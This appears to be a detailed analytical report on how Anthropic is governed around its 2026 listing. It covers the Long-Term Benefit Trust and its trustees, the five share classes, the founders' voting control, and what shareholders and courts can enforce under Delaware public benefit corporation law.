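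The Trust therefore took about a year and a half to use the majority it had been entitled to since November 2024, then lost it within months. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops, and the Trust had not found a replacement by October 7. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders. As chief executive, Dario Amodei had an extra vote to break ties, unless he had a conflict of interest in the matter. So while Anthropic was preparing its IPO, the Trust's directors could not outvote the others, although the Trust could have changed that by filling the empty seat.

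The Trust chose experienced executives for the board, none of them AI safety researchers. In a statement published by Anthropic, the Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, said Hastings was chosen for his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Narasimhan had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. That experience is relevant because a drug company also has to prove that a product is safe enough to sell while competitors try to reach the market first. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, found that Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee in October.

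### The September 2026 amendment

In September 2026, as it prepared for the IPO, Anthropic amended its charter and carried out a 1-for-1,000 reverse split of the Class T stock, which merged the Trust's 1,000 shares into one. The Trust lost nothing, because the right to elect directors belongs to Class T as a whole, and the Trust held all the Class T stock before and after the split.

The charter no longer contained another rule that had once limited the Trust. Earlier versions let an agreement with investors list decisions that needed approval from either the investors' director or at least 61% of the board. A Trust majority of three on the old five-member board would have been only 60%, and its four directors on a board of seven would have needed a fifth vote. The investors' agreement is not public, so it is unclear which decisions the rule covered. The agreement may still give the investors'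 director some special powers, as loops pointed out.

In early October, loops expected another, more important amendment just before the IPO closed that would give the founders special voting rights. Anthropic did create such rights for the listing, through the founders' Class F share.

### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a search that lasted a year. Only Shah was still serving in October 2026.

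| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the research organisation RAND | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher, founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | By April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of the development charity Evidence Action | 2023 | January 2026 |
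| Zach Robinson | Interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice of the California Supreme Court | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | |

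The Trust never had all five trustees between December 2023 and October 2026. It had only three from April 2024 to June 2025. Chris Stubbs filled one of two open seats, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026), and the other was still vacant.

The later appointees brought expertise in policy and public institutions. Anthropic linked Fontaine's appointment to AI's growing importance for national security. Its reasons for appointing Cuéllar included his background in law and international affairs, and its reasons for appointing Bernanke included AI's likely effects on the economy. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

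That description is fair, but it would have been nearly as fair in 2023. Christiano was the only one of the first five trustees whose main work was AI safety research. The Trust lost most of its safety expertise when he left in 2024, two years before Bernanke and Stubbs arrived, and it appointed no other specialist afterwards. Cuéllar, who had co-led a California working group on the most advanced AI models, came closest among the later trustees, but he served for only about seven months. Anthropic's S-1 still listed AI safety first among the fields in which trustees are meant to have expertise.

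The trustees' main job is to choose directors, and people who have run large institutions may well be better at that than AI researchers. But Anthropic (2026) also gave them the job of advising its leaders on reducing AI's risks, and they receive reports on new models' capabilities and safeguards before release. If no trustee can judge whether these reports are technically sound, the trustees have to rely on Anthropic's staff or find outside advisers. The Trust can ask the company to pay for advisers, and it had an empty seat that it could have given to a safety researcher.

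Cuéllar, a former judge, left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees who hope for a senior job at Anthropic would have a reason not to upset its managers, even if they owned no shares, though one such move doesn't show that Cuéllar was too lenient as a trustee. In September 2026, Christiano, by contrast, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls Anthropic's main competitor.

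Also, no outside body picks the trustees. In an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees might help protect the mission but might also make the Trust less independent.

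### Was the Trust powerless?

The best-known criticism of the Trust came from Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about the conduct of AI companies. Anthropic often cited the Trust as a reason to believe it would put safety above profit. In *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Stein-Perlman replied that the company had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic had not said how large that majority had to be. Amazon and Google owned big stakes and might reach it easily. Even without a vote, trustees might avoid conflict with stockholders for fear of losing their powers.

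The lawyers had already explained this "failsafe" in 2023. Nobody had tried a structure like the Trust before, they said, so there had to be a way to fix a serious flaw even if the trustees refused. The majority needed would rise over time, as Anthropic gained experience with the Trust and its AI became more powerful. This is a sensible reason to have a failsafe, but it doesn't show how easy the failsafe was to use.

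Israel told Time in May 2024 that neither Amazon nor Google owned voting shares, so they could not elect directors and their shares would not count towards the majority needed to change the Trust. The lack of voting shares removed the simplest way for big technology companies to take control, but it did not settle what other investors could do.

Stein-Perlman then got the charter from the State of Delaware and published the missing percentages in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). There were two ways to approve a change to the Trust's rights.

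| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First way: separate approval by three groups | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock, from the first main funding round | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Second way: all voting stock together, without Class T | At least 75% | At least 85% |

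Stein-Perlman thought the first column set a low bar, and that Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently large supermajorities" was misleading if it referred to these rules. The criticism is fair for the first way, which until November 2025 needed only a bare majority of each group. But the charter also required at least 75% of the board to agree. On a board of seven, six directors would have had to vote for the change, including at least three of the Trust's four.

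The founders' position mattered more than the critics noticed. They could block the first way by themselves, because it needed the support of most of their own stock, and they could probably block the second way too. Before the offering, they owned about 1.7 billion of Anthropic's roughly 12 billion shares, or 14%. Because Amazon's and Google's shares carried no votes, the founders probably held more than 15% of the vote, which is enough to prevent an 85% majority. Investors who wanted to weaken the Trust for profit would therefore have had to win over some of the founders first.

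This depends on the charter agreeing with the Trust's own governing agreement, which Stein-Perlman worried might contain an easier way to change the Trust. Morley and colleagues had written that the charter, the trust agreement and related contracts all use the same amendment process, which suggests that the percentages are also the same. However, loops found nothing in the 2026 charter that let other stockholders override the Trust. On that reading, any such power had to be in the trust agreement, which outsiders couldn't check.

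Stein-Perlman also worried that the trust agreement lets Anthropic, and groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough, "enforce" the Trust, but this worry was probably a misunderstanding. The clause most likely lets them sue only when trustees act against the Trust's purpose, and doesn't let them give the trustees orders. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees broke its rules, so somebody else needs that right, and Delaware law allows the agreement to say who. Stockholders could still try to use the right against trustees whose interpretation of the Trust's purpose they disliked.

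The complaint that the Trust was slow has held up better. It was due to elect its first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic didn't announce the choice of Kreps until late May 2024. The long wait for a majority and the vacancy after Kreps left fit the same pattern. A right to appoint directors doesn't come with a deadline, and the trustees may have been satisfied with the board as it was or had trouble finding people without conflicts of interest. Still, taking many months to fill a seat makes it harder to believe that the Trust would act quickly in an emergency, as it is supposed to.

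Readers of Stein-Perlman's first post also argued over the word "powerless". One said it should apply only if a simple majority of stockholders could stop the Trust from doing its job, and put the chance of that below 5%. Others pointed to OpenAI, whose board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had the legal right to fire him, but he returned within five days after pressure from staff, investors and OpenAI's partner Microsoft. On this view, a high voting threshold is not enough to protect the Trust's power, because its directors would also need to withstand a revolt by employees who own valuable shares.

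Anthropic's own account of the Trust in 2024 did not make it sound strong. When investors asked that same week whether they should expect similar trouble, Israel assured them that it couldn't happen at Anthropic, partly because directors chosen by the Trust owe stockholders the same legal duties as the other directors do. The Trust, not investors, decides whether its directors keep their seats, so Time went too far in concluding that they would also face similar incentives to the others. But Anthropic's assurances that these directors would behave normally gave outsiders less reason to expect them to oppose a profitable but dangerous plan.

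Stein-Perlman took the secrecy as a sign that the details were weak, since strong ones would have made Anthropic look good. A commenter suggested instead that strong details might have frightened investors who had just watched the events at OpenAI. Both explanations are plausible, and publishing the trust agreement would have shown which was right. In early October 2026, the agreement was still unpublished, as was a separate voting agreement that might limit which directors the Trust can choose. loops expected that the IPO might make both documents public, and later that month the S-1 revealed more about who can override the Trust.

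## Who controls Anthropic now that it is listed?

Two small groups control Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the directors, and the seven founders decide almost everything else that shareholders vote on, including who fills the other board seats. Public shareholders can win a vote only if most of the founders agree with them or the founders are divided. The founders can't remove the Trust on their own, but they probably can if the employees join them.

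### The five share classes

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them. Most of the table below comes from the cover of the S-1, which describes who holds each class and what its holders can vote on. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains when the founders' share ends, and Rijo explains how employees can lose theirs.

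| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits | What ends or converts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes | Nothing; it is not convertible |
| E | Employees, but not the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No | The employee joins a competitor |
| F | The Founder LLC (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No | Fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the LLC for 90 days |
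| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, but has no general vote | No | No expiry date |

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the powers of the Class T and Class F shares can't be added into a single percentage, because the shares apply to different questions. For example, the Trust has no vote when shareholders decide on executive pay, and the founders have no vote on who fills the Trust's seats.

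Class N shares have no votes while Anthropic's suppliers own them. If Amazon sold its roughly 1.9 billion shares to outside investors, they would become Class A shares with one vote each. Every other Class A holder would then have a smaller part of the 49.9%, while the founders would keep their 50.1%. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds another 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of the company.

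### How the founders use their share

Anthropic's Class F share carries however many votes it takes to reach 50.1% of the total, so issuing new shares doesn't dilute its voting power. In most companies with special founder shares, each of those shares carries a fixed number of votes, often ten, so the founders' voting power shrinks as the company issues more ordinary shares.

The Founder LLC votes the share as a majority of its members choose, so any four of the seven founders can control the general vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). The members are the two Amodeis, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member, although Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that people often call him a co-founder.

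Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. Neither side has four votes, so the LLC must generally split the Class F votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 70% of Class A votes favour the proposal, so do 70% of the Class F votes, and it passes. Class A holders therefore decide the result whenever the founders are deadlocked. Deadlock should be rare while there are seven founders, because one side of a yes-or-no vote will have a majority unless somebody abstains. It would be more likely with six or four founders, because they could split evenly.

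As founders leave, fewer people will be needed to control the vote. A majority is three people when the LLC has five members and two when it has three. The arrangement ends only when fewer than three remain for 90 days, so two people could control 50.1% of the general vote for as long as the third stayed in the LLC. Anthropic writes on the cover that the seven will "initially" be the only members, which seems to leave room for new ones, but the 90-day rule counts only the original founders.

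The founders have more than 50.1% of the voting power because they also own about 1.67 billion Class A shares. After the offering, there were 13.4 billion shares in existence. Amazon, Google, the Public Benefit Fund and the other buyers in the private placement hold about 4.7 billion Class N shares, which leaves roughly 8.7 billion voting shares. Every 1,000 general votes are therefore divided approximately as follows.

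| Holder | Votes out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Founder LLC, through Class F | 501 |
| Founders, through their own Class A shares | 96 |
| Buyers in the IPO | 65 |
| All other Class A holders | 338 |

IPO investors paid $93.5 billion for shares that carry about 6.5% of the general vote. This estimate is rough because other partners may hold more Class N shares, but no plausible correction would change who wins a general vote.

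### Giving away the money and keeping the votes

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. At most companies with special founder shares, founders who gave away that much would lose control. For example, if the founders held the same 12.5% of a company in shares with ten votes each, they would start with about 59% of the vote. Such shares usually lose their extra votes when given away, so after giving away 80% of them, the founders would own 2.5% of the company and have about 20% of the vote.

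An Anthropic founder with 240 million shares could give away 192 million and keep 48 million, worth almost $6 billion at the closing price of December 3. If all seven founders did this, the votes from their own Class A shares would fall from 96 to about 19 out of every 1,000, but the Founder LLC would still have 501. The founders would then control 52% of the general vote with 2.5% of the company's shares.

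Lichtenberg reports that founders could give away up to 98% of their shares and keep their say in the LLC. If all seven gave away that much, they would together own about 0.25% of the company, and any four of them could still decide the general vote.

This makes it easier for founders to give to charity, because they can do so without losing control. It also weakens the usual argument for trusting founders with extra votes, which is that they lose a lot of their own money if they run the company badly. A founder who kept only 2% of their current holding would still have more than $500 million at stake, but their own loss would be tiny compared with any loss they caused other shareholders.

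Two charities that own Anthropic shares have given Dario Amodei irrevocable authority to vote those shares, according to Rijo, in proxy agreements that Anthropic filed with the S-1. If other charities agree to the same terms, founders could give away shares and keep even the ordinary votes.

### Electing the other directors

If the board keeps its seven seats, the Trust fills four and the general vote decides the other three. As Popular AI reports, the Trust and the Founder LLC can therefore elect every director together. Investors seem to have lost the reserved seat they had before the listing.

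A group of pension funds might nominate a rival to one of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. If they persuaded every Class A holder except the founders, their candidate would get about 403 votes out of 1,000. But if four founders preferred the sitting director and voted the Class F share accordingly, that director would have 501 votes before any founder cast an ordinary one, and the pension funds would lose. In practice they would lose by more, because many small shareholders don't vote and the LLC always can.

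The pension funds' best chance would be a split among the founders. If no candidate had the support of at least four founders, the Class F votes would follow the Class A votes. The founders own about a fifth of the voting Class A shares, so they would still have some influence, but public shareholders voting together could outvote them.

### A safety proposal that every public shareholder supports

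Shareholders of listed US companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting if they meet the SEC's conditions. Suppose a shareholder proposes that Anthropic have outside experts test every new model for an extra month before release, and every shareholder except the founders votes for it.

The proposal has 403 votes out of 1,000. If four founders oppose it, the LLC casts 501 votes against, and the proposal fails even if the other three founders support it with their own shares. If four founders support it, it passes easily, but those founders could probably have asked management for longer tests without a vote. Anthropic warns in the filing that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

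Even a majority vote might not change much, because most shareholder proposals in the United States are only advice to the board. The directors could still decide against an extra month of tests.

The vote could still embarrass Anthropic. Listed companies must publish the number of votes for and against each proposal, so anyone could subtract the Class F votes and see that nearly all the other shareholders wanted longer tests. Because Anthropic's reputation depends on safety, it would have trouble explaining why its founders had voted against the longer tests. This influence is weak, and it works only if the founders or the directors care about the criticism.

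### Removing the chief executive

Shareholders can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, because appointing and dismissing a chief executive is normally the board's job. The trustees can't either, because the S-1 expressly gives the Trust no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI notes. They would have to act through the directors they choose.

The Trust's four directors on a full board of seven could remove Amodei even if the other three voted against it. The Trust would first have to fill the seat that was still empty in October, because three votes against three is only a tie. Amodei's tie-breaking vote under the old charter would not have counted here, because a vote on his own job is surely a conflict of interest.

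If one of the Trust's directors refused to vote for the removal, the trustees could replace that director and have the board vote again. The founders couldn't use the Class F share to stop this, because it has no role in choosing the Trust's directors. But they could keep Amodei on the board as an ordinary director, because they control the other three seats.

The founders have less formal power than the Trust to remove Amodei as chief executive. On paper, the Trust can dismiss him without the founders. If the other six founders wanted to remove him and he refused to go, they could fill the three non-Trust seats with people who agreed with them, but they would still need the vote of at least one director chosen by the Trust.

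A dismissal would be harder in practice. The founders could respond by asking employees to vote with them to overrule the Trust. OpenAI's staff had no such vote in 2023, but they still helped get Sam Altman reinstated. Anthropic's trustees would need good reasons they could explain in public, and probably a replacement the staff respected.

### Changing or abolishing the Trust

The founders can't abolish the Trust with their 50.1% of the vote alone. The Trust's power comes from its Class T stock, which no one else holds, and Delaware law normally gives the holders of a class of stock a separate vote on charter changes that would harm their special rights. The board must also approve a charter change before shareholders vote on it, and the Trust chooses most of the board.

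Amending the arrangement is easier if the trustees agree. In 2023, Morley and colleagues wrote that an amendment with the trustees' consent also needed the agreement of either the stockholders or the directors. The directors' agreement would be enough only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. The Trust gained that power in November 2024, so the stockholders presumably now have to agree as well.

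The "failsafe" majority of stockholders was the only route that didn't need the trustees' agreement. In early October 2026, loops could not find this provision in the charter, which allowed the Class T stock to become ordinary stock only if the Trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

Anthropic published that agreement with the S-1 less than three weeks later. Rijo lists the trust agreement as Exhibit 99.1 and the founders' agreement as Exhibit 99.2, along with an investors' rights agreement. Anyone can now read the rules that Stein-Perlman and loops had complained about not seeing.

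Under the new structure, the founders and the employees can overrule the Trust together, according to Mowshowitz. The employees vote through their Class E shares. Popular AI describes these as carrying votes on "specified protections", which fits an arrangement in which employees help guard the Trust. A change that the trustees opposed would then need two approvals:

1. At least four of the seven founders agree to use the Class F share for it.
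2. Enough employees vote for it with their Class E shares.

The main accounts of the filing don't include the size of the majority needed among employees. Popular founders could probably win more than half the staff in a dispute with trustees whom few employees had met, but winning 85% would be much harder. The percentages in the pre-listing charter are no guide, because they applied to the founders' old voting stock and to several kinds of preferred stock, which companies normally convert into common stock at an IPO. It is also unclear whether Class A holders have any part in the decision. If the rules require a large majority of all votes, as one of the old routes did, the founders would need the support of many Class A holders too.

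The change matters even without the exact number. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the Trust. If nobody can remove the guardians of a mission, nobody can correct them when they do the job badly. The listing seems to have moved the power to end the Trust from investors to insiders. This protects the Trust better against shareholders who want more profit, but less well against founders who have the staff's support.

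Relying on employees to protect the Trust has advantages and drawbacks. They know more about Anthropic's models than any pension fund does, and many took their jobs partly because of the mission. But they also own stock, so they may lose money if the Trust delays a profitable model, and the founders are their bosses. Employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares. This prevents rivals from gaining votes by hiring Anthropic's staff, but it also means that a safety researcher who leaves for a rival in protest can no longer vote to protect the Trust.

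According to Reuters' report on KSL, even if somebody with no duty to Anthropic's mission obtained the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But if the Trust lost its right to elect directors and those seats passed to the general vote, the founders would choose the whole board.

### When the founders leave

Once the Class F share is gone, the Class A shares will carry the whole general vote. Public shareholders will then be able to elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose and pass proposals that the founders would have blocked. By then, these shareholders may include many new holders, such as charities that received shares from the founders or investors who bought shares from Amazon.

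Anthropic has made it hard for them to use this power quickly. When the Class F share ends, the board will divide into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, according to Reuters. Only one group will face election each year. Staggered boards like this were once a common defence against hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have gone back to electing every director each year.

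On a board of seven, the groups might have two, two and three members. If each group included one of the three directors elected by the general vote, a hostile buyer with most of the Class A shares would have to win three annual elections in a row to fill those seats. The buyer would then have three seats, and the Trust would still have four.

So the staggered board adds little protection while the Trust exists. The staggered board would matter much more if the Trust and the Class T share were both gone. A buyer would then need to win at least two annual elections to gain a majority, and after the first defeat the remaining directors would have about a year to find another buyer or win shareholders back. The delay would also protect directors who were doing a bad job.

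Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. It will still choose most of the board, and no other group will automatically have half the general vote. The founders' part in any joint override would presumably end with their share of that vote. The replacement matters a lot because a Trust that nobody could overrule would have almost unchecked control of a very large company. Anthropic says its rules for such situations are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

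This may be a long way off. Five of the seven founders would have to leave the LLC first, and they have no deadline for doing so.

### A controlled company

Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that one holder or group has most of the power to elect directors. It qualifies because the Trust alone can elect a majority of the board (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Nasdaq lets such companies skip some of its requirements for independent directors. The exemption makes sense for an ordinary company with a majority owner, who can replace the directors anyway.

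Anthropic uses the exemption to seat Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations and corporate governance. Nasdaq otherwise calls for independent directors to do this work. Such committees usually suggest candidates for the board, assess the board's performance and recommend who should sit on its other committees. Amodei therefore helps oversee the board that supervises her and her brother.

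The seat gives Amodei less extra power than it might appear to, because the Trust chooses its own directors and the founders would decide the other elections even if only independent directors sat on the committee. But the committee may influence which directors get the most sensitive work, such as places on the safety and risk committee. It is a little odd that the Trust, which should be independent of management, gives Anthropic the exemption that lets one of its top managers sit on this committee.

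Even with the exemption, US rules still require an audit committee of independent directors. Reed Hastings, whom the Trust chose, is the lead independent director. That role usually includes speaking for the outside directors when they disagree with management.

### Meta, SpaceX and The New York Times

Anthropic's founders needed extra votes to control the company because they owned only 14% of it. In August, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* pointed out that without these votes, the founders would have only a limited say once public shareholders arrived. The listing also gave Anthropic's leaders extra voting power for the first time, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

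Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta through shares with extra votes, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* reports, and SpaceX's two classes of stock give Elon Musk similar control. Zuckerberg can therefore choose Meta's whole board and, through it, the chief executive, a job he holds himself. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei needs three other founders to win a general vote, and even all seven founders together can't choose most of the directors. But Zuckerberg has to keep his special shares to keep his votes, whereas Anthropic's founders can give away almost all of their shares without losing theirs.

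The Trust is closer to the arrangement at The New York Times Company. Members of the Ochs-Sulzberger family control most of its Class B shares through a trust, and those shares elect about 70% of the directors. Both arrangements aim to protect an institution with a public purpose from investors who might want to change it. Unlike the newspaper's trust, which serves a family, Anthropic's has no owners to benefit. Public shareholders of the Times elect the remaining 30% or so of the directors, but Anthropic's can't count on electing any, because the founders control the seats that the Trust doesn't.

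A trust picks most of Anthropic's board, and the founders control the remaining votes. The founders have less power over the directors than Meta's do, and the public has less than it does at the Times.

Special voting shares have become common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among all IPOs that year, 41% had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

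Ritter found that since 1980, technology companies with two classes of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This is good evidence that extra founder votes don't usually ruin an investment within three years, but it doesn't prove that the votes caused the better returns. Founders of the most promising companies can demand more control because investors will accept worse terms to own the stock, so those companies might have done just as well with a single class.

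Three years is also too short to test the main worry, that founders lose their skill or interest and nobody can replace them. Anthropic is unlike most companies in any historical average, since few have listed at close to its value and almost no founders could keep control with so few shares.

### Should investors have so little say?

The case for limiting investors' power is clearest when AI companies are racing each other. Suppose Anthropic's researchers find a worrying fault in a new model three weeks before release, and fixing it would take six months. OpenAI would gain customers in the meantime, and Anthropic's shares would probably fall. Anthropic's directors could still delay the release if they thought it right, because investors can't threaten to replace them as they could in a company with ordinary voting.

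The Information reported in August that the founders' extra votes were intended to protect them from outside shareholder pressure. This protection also limits the problem of externalities, since shareholders profit from an early release but bear only a small part of any harm it does to the public. The founders may misjudge these risks, but they have said for years that they take them seriously. A buyer also can't gain control of the company on the open market, which fits Anthropic's long-standing concern about powerful AI reaching authoritarian governments.

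The objection is that protection from investors doesn't make anybody care about safety. The founders could use their 501 votes to release a dangerous model early as well as to delay one, and public shareholders who objected would lose the vote either way. Anthropic calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Wise replies that shareholders have to take this on faith because they can't change it. The founders could also keep their share for decades, and they may change in that time.

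The Trust is the main answer to this objection, and it makes Anthropic's founders more accountable than Zuckerberg or Musk. Its directors can remove the chief executive, and its power has no expiry date. But the Trust is strong only if the trustees will use their powers against founders they know well, and if employees won't help the founders overrule the trustees. The founders therefore have the most freedom when they and most of the staff are making the same mistake, which is also when a check would be most useful.

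Investors might not correct that mistake either. They have shown little interest in forcing AI companies to slow down, and giving them more votes would most likely add pressure for faster growth. That makes the limits on public shareholders easier to defend than the founders' power to overrule the Trust. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10* (Frazier, 2026), a discussion of the S-1, Frazier and the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita considered what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Voting rights can't make people want to keep such a commitment, though they can protect those who do. A stricter design could have let the founders keep their votes on ordinary business but required consent from the trustees or another independent body for any change to the Trust.

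## What can shareholders and courts enforce in a public benefit corporation?

Courts can require Anthropic's directors to consider the public interest, but they will rarely overrule the balance the directors choose. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, and they are unlikely to win. Listing made suing much easier, because a group now needs about 24,100 shares, valued at the offer price, instead of roughly 240 million. The company probably faces a greater legal risk from misleading investors about safety, but any damages would go to investors, not to people harmed by its models.

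### The duty to balance three interests

Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, created the public benefit corporation in 2013, according to the law firm Dechert (2026). Under sections 361 to 368 of the state's corporate law (*Public Benefit Corporations*, Delaware Code), directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter.

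Directors have to balance these interests, but they have a lot of freedom in how they do it because the law doesn't rank or weight them. One board could delay a new model by six months and another could release it at once, and both could have met the duty.

This freedom matters most when somebody offers to buy the company. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must then seek the best price reasonably available, a rule called *Revlon* after a 1980s takeover case. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Gadinis said Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the effect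 on the public.

Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, confirmed this on July 29, 2026 in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. *Berkeley Law professor* (Gadinis, 2026), a Fortune article, quotes the court's view that directors of traditional corporations must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", while directors of public benefit corporations must balance that goal against other interests.

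The ruling matters less for a takeover of Anthropic, since nobody can buy control without the founders' agreement. But the same reasoning should protect a board that gives up revenue to make a model safer. It should also protect a board that accepts more risk to earn revenue, as long as the directors considered both safety and revenue.

### A report every two years

At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success.

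The board chooses the objectives and the standards itself. A company can commit in its charter or bylaws to report more often, publish the statement, or have an outside body certify its work, but the law requires none of these. The lack of a publication requirement matters little for a listed company, because anyone can buy a share and receive the statement. The lack of an outside standard matters more, because Anthropic could, for example, set a goal for biomedical research, meet it and report success without measuring whether its models had become more dangerous.

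Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, thinks people surrounded by Silicon Valley's optimism might not ask the right questions about it. She expects the real test to come when providing the public benefit costs the company money.

### Who can sue

Section 367 lets shareholders sue over the balance only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

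Anthropic had about 12 billion shares before the offering, so the 2% needed to sue was roughly 240 million shares, about as many as each founder owned. Only the founders, Amazon, Google and perhaps a few large funds could have sued alone. After the two sales, 2% was about 268 million shares, worth $22 billion at $83 each. Listing lowered the minimum to $2 million of stock, which was 24,097 shares at that price, or about 1/11,000 of a 2% stake.

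Holders can combine their shares to reach the minimum. At the offer price, 241 people with 100 shares each would have had enough. The shares are valued on the day the suit begins, so fewer are needed as the share price rises. At the closing price of December 3, 16,524 shares would have been enough. The section's requirement is based on shares rather than votes, so Amazon's non-voting Class N shares should qualify too.

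The public can't sue directors over how they balance competing interests. Under section 365(b), a person's interest in the public benefit or in the company's other effects doesn't create a duty for directors to that person. Someone harmed by a cyberattack that used Claude might have a claim under other laws, such as negligence law, but couldn't sue Anthropic's directors for giving safety too little weight. State attorneys general can usually take a charity to court for neglecting its purpose, but sections 361 to 368 give them no such role for public benefit corporations. A campaign group could still buy $2 million of shares and sue as a stockholder.

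The Trust probably can't bring this kind of suit either, because its single Class T share has no economic rights and is far less than 2% of the total. It would have to use its power over directors, which may not amount to control of a majority of the board. Ortutay reports that the Trust elects three of the seven directors directly. It nominates a fourth, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal. Gadinis warned that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority" of the board. The founders might therefore be able to stop the trustees from replacing the fourth director, whose vote they would need for a majority.

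### Why such a suit would be hard to win

Suppose Anthropic shortens the safety tests of a new model to release it before a competitor's, and a group of shareholders sues. Under section 365(b), the directors have done their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The shareholders would have to show that this protection, which lawyers call a safe harbour, didn't apply.

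If the directors had read the test results, heard from the safety staff and discussed the risks, they were probably informed. Some sensible people would approve of an early release, especially if the results so far looked good. A court wouldn't ask whether a longer test would have been wiser.

The shareholders might do better by arguing that a director had a conflict of interest. But under section 365(c), owning the company's stock alone creates a conflict only if it would do so in an ordinary corporation. Dario Amodei's large holding alone would therefore not normally disqualify him from voting on the release.

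Even if the shareholders won, the directors might not have to pay damages. Delaware lets companies protect directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365(c), if a director has no conflict of interest, failing to balance the interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose, unless the charter provides otherwise. A court could still block or reverse the decision, but by then the model might have been in use for months.

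Many suits over directors' duties are derivative, meaning shareholders sue on the company's behalf and the company receives any damages. The shareholders must normally have owned stock when the directors made the decision being challenged, so people who bought in the IPO would struggle to challenge earlier decisions. Shareholders must also ask the board to sue first, or show why asking would be pointless.

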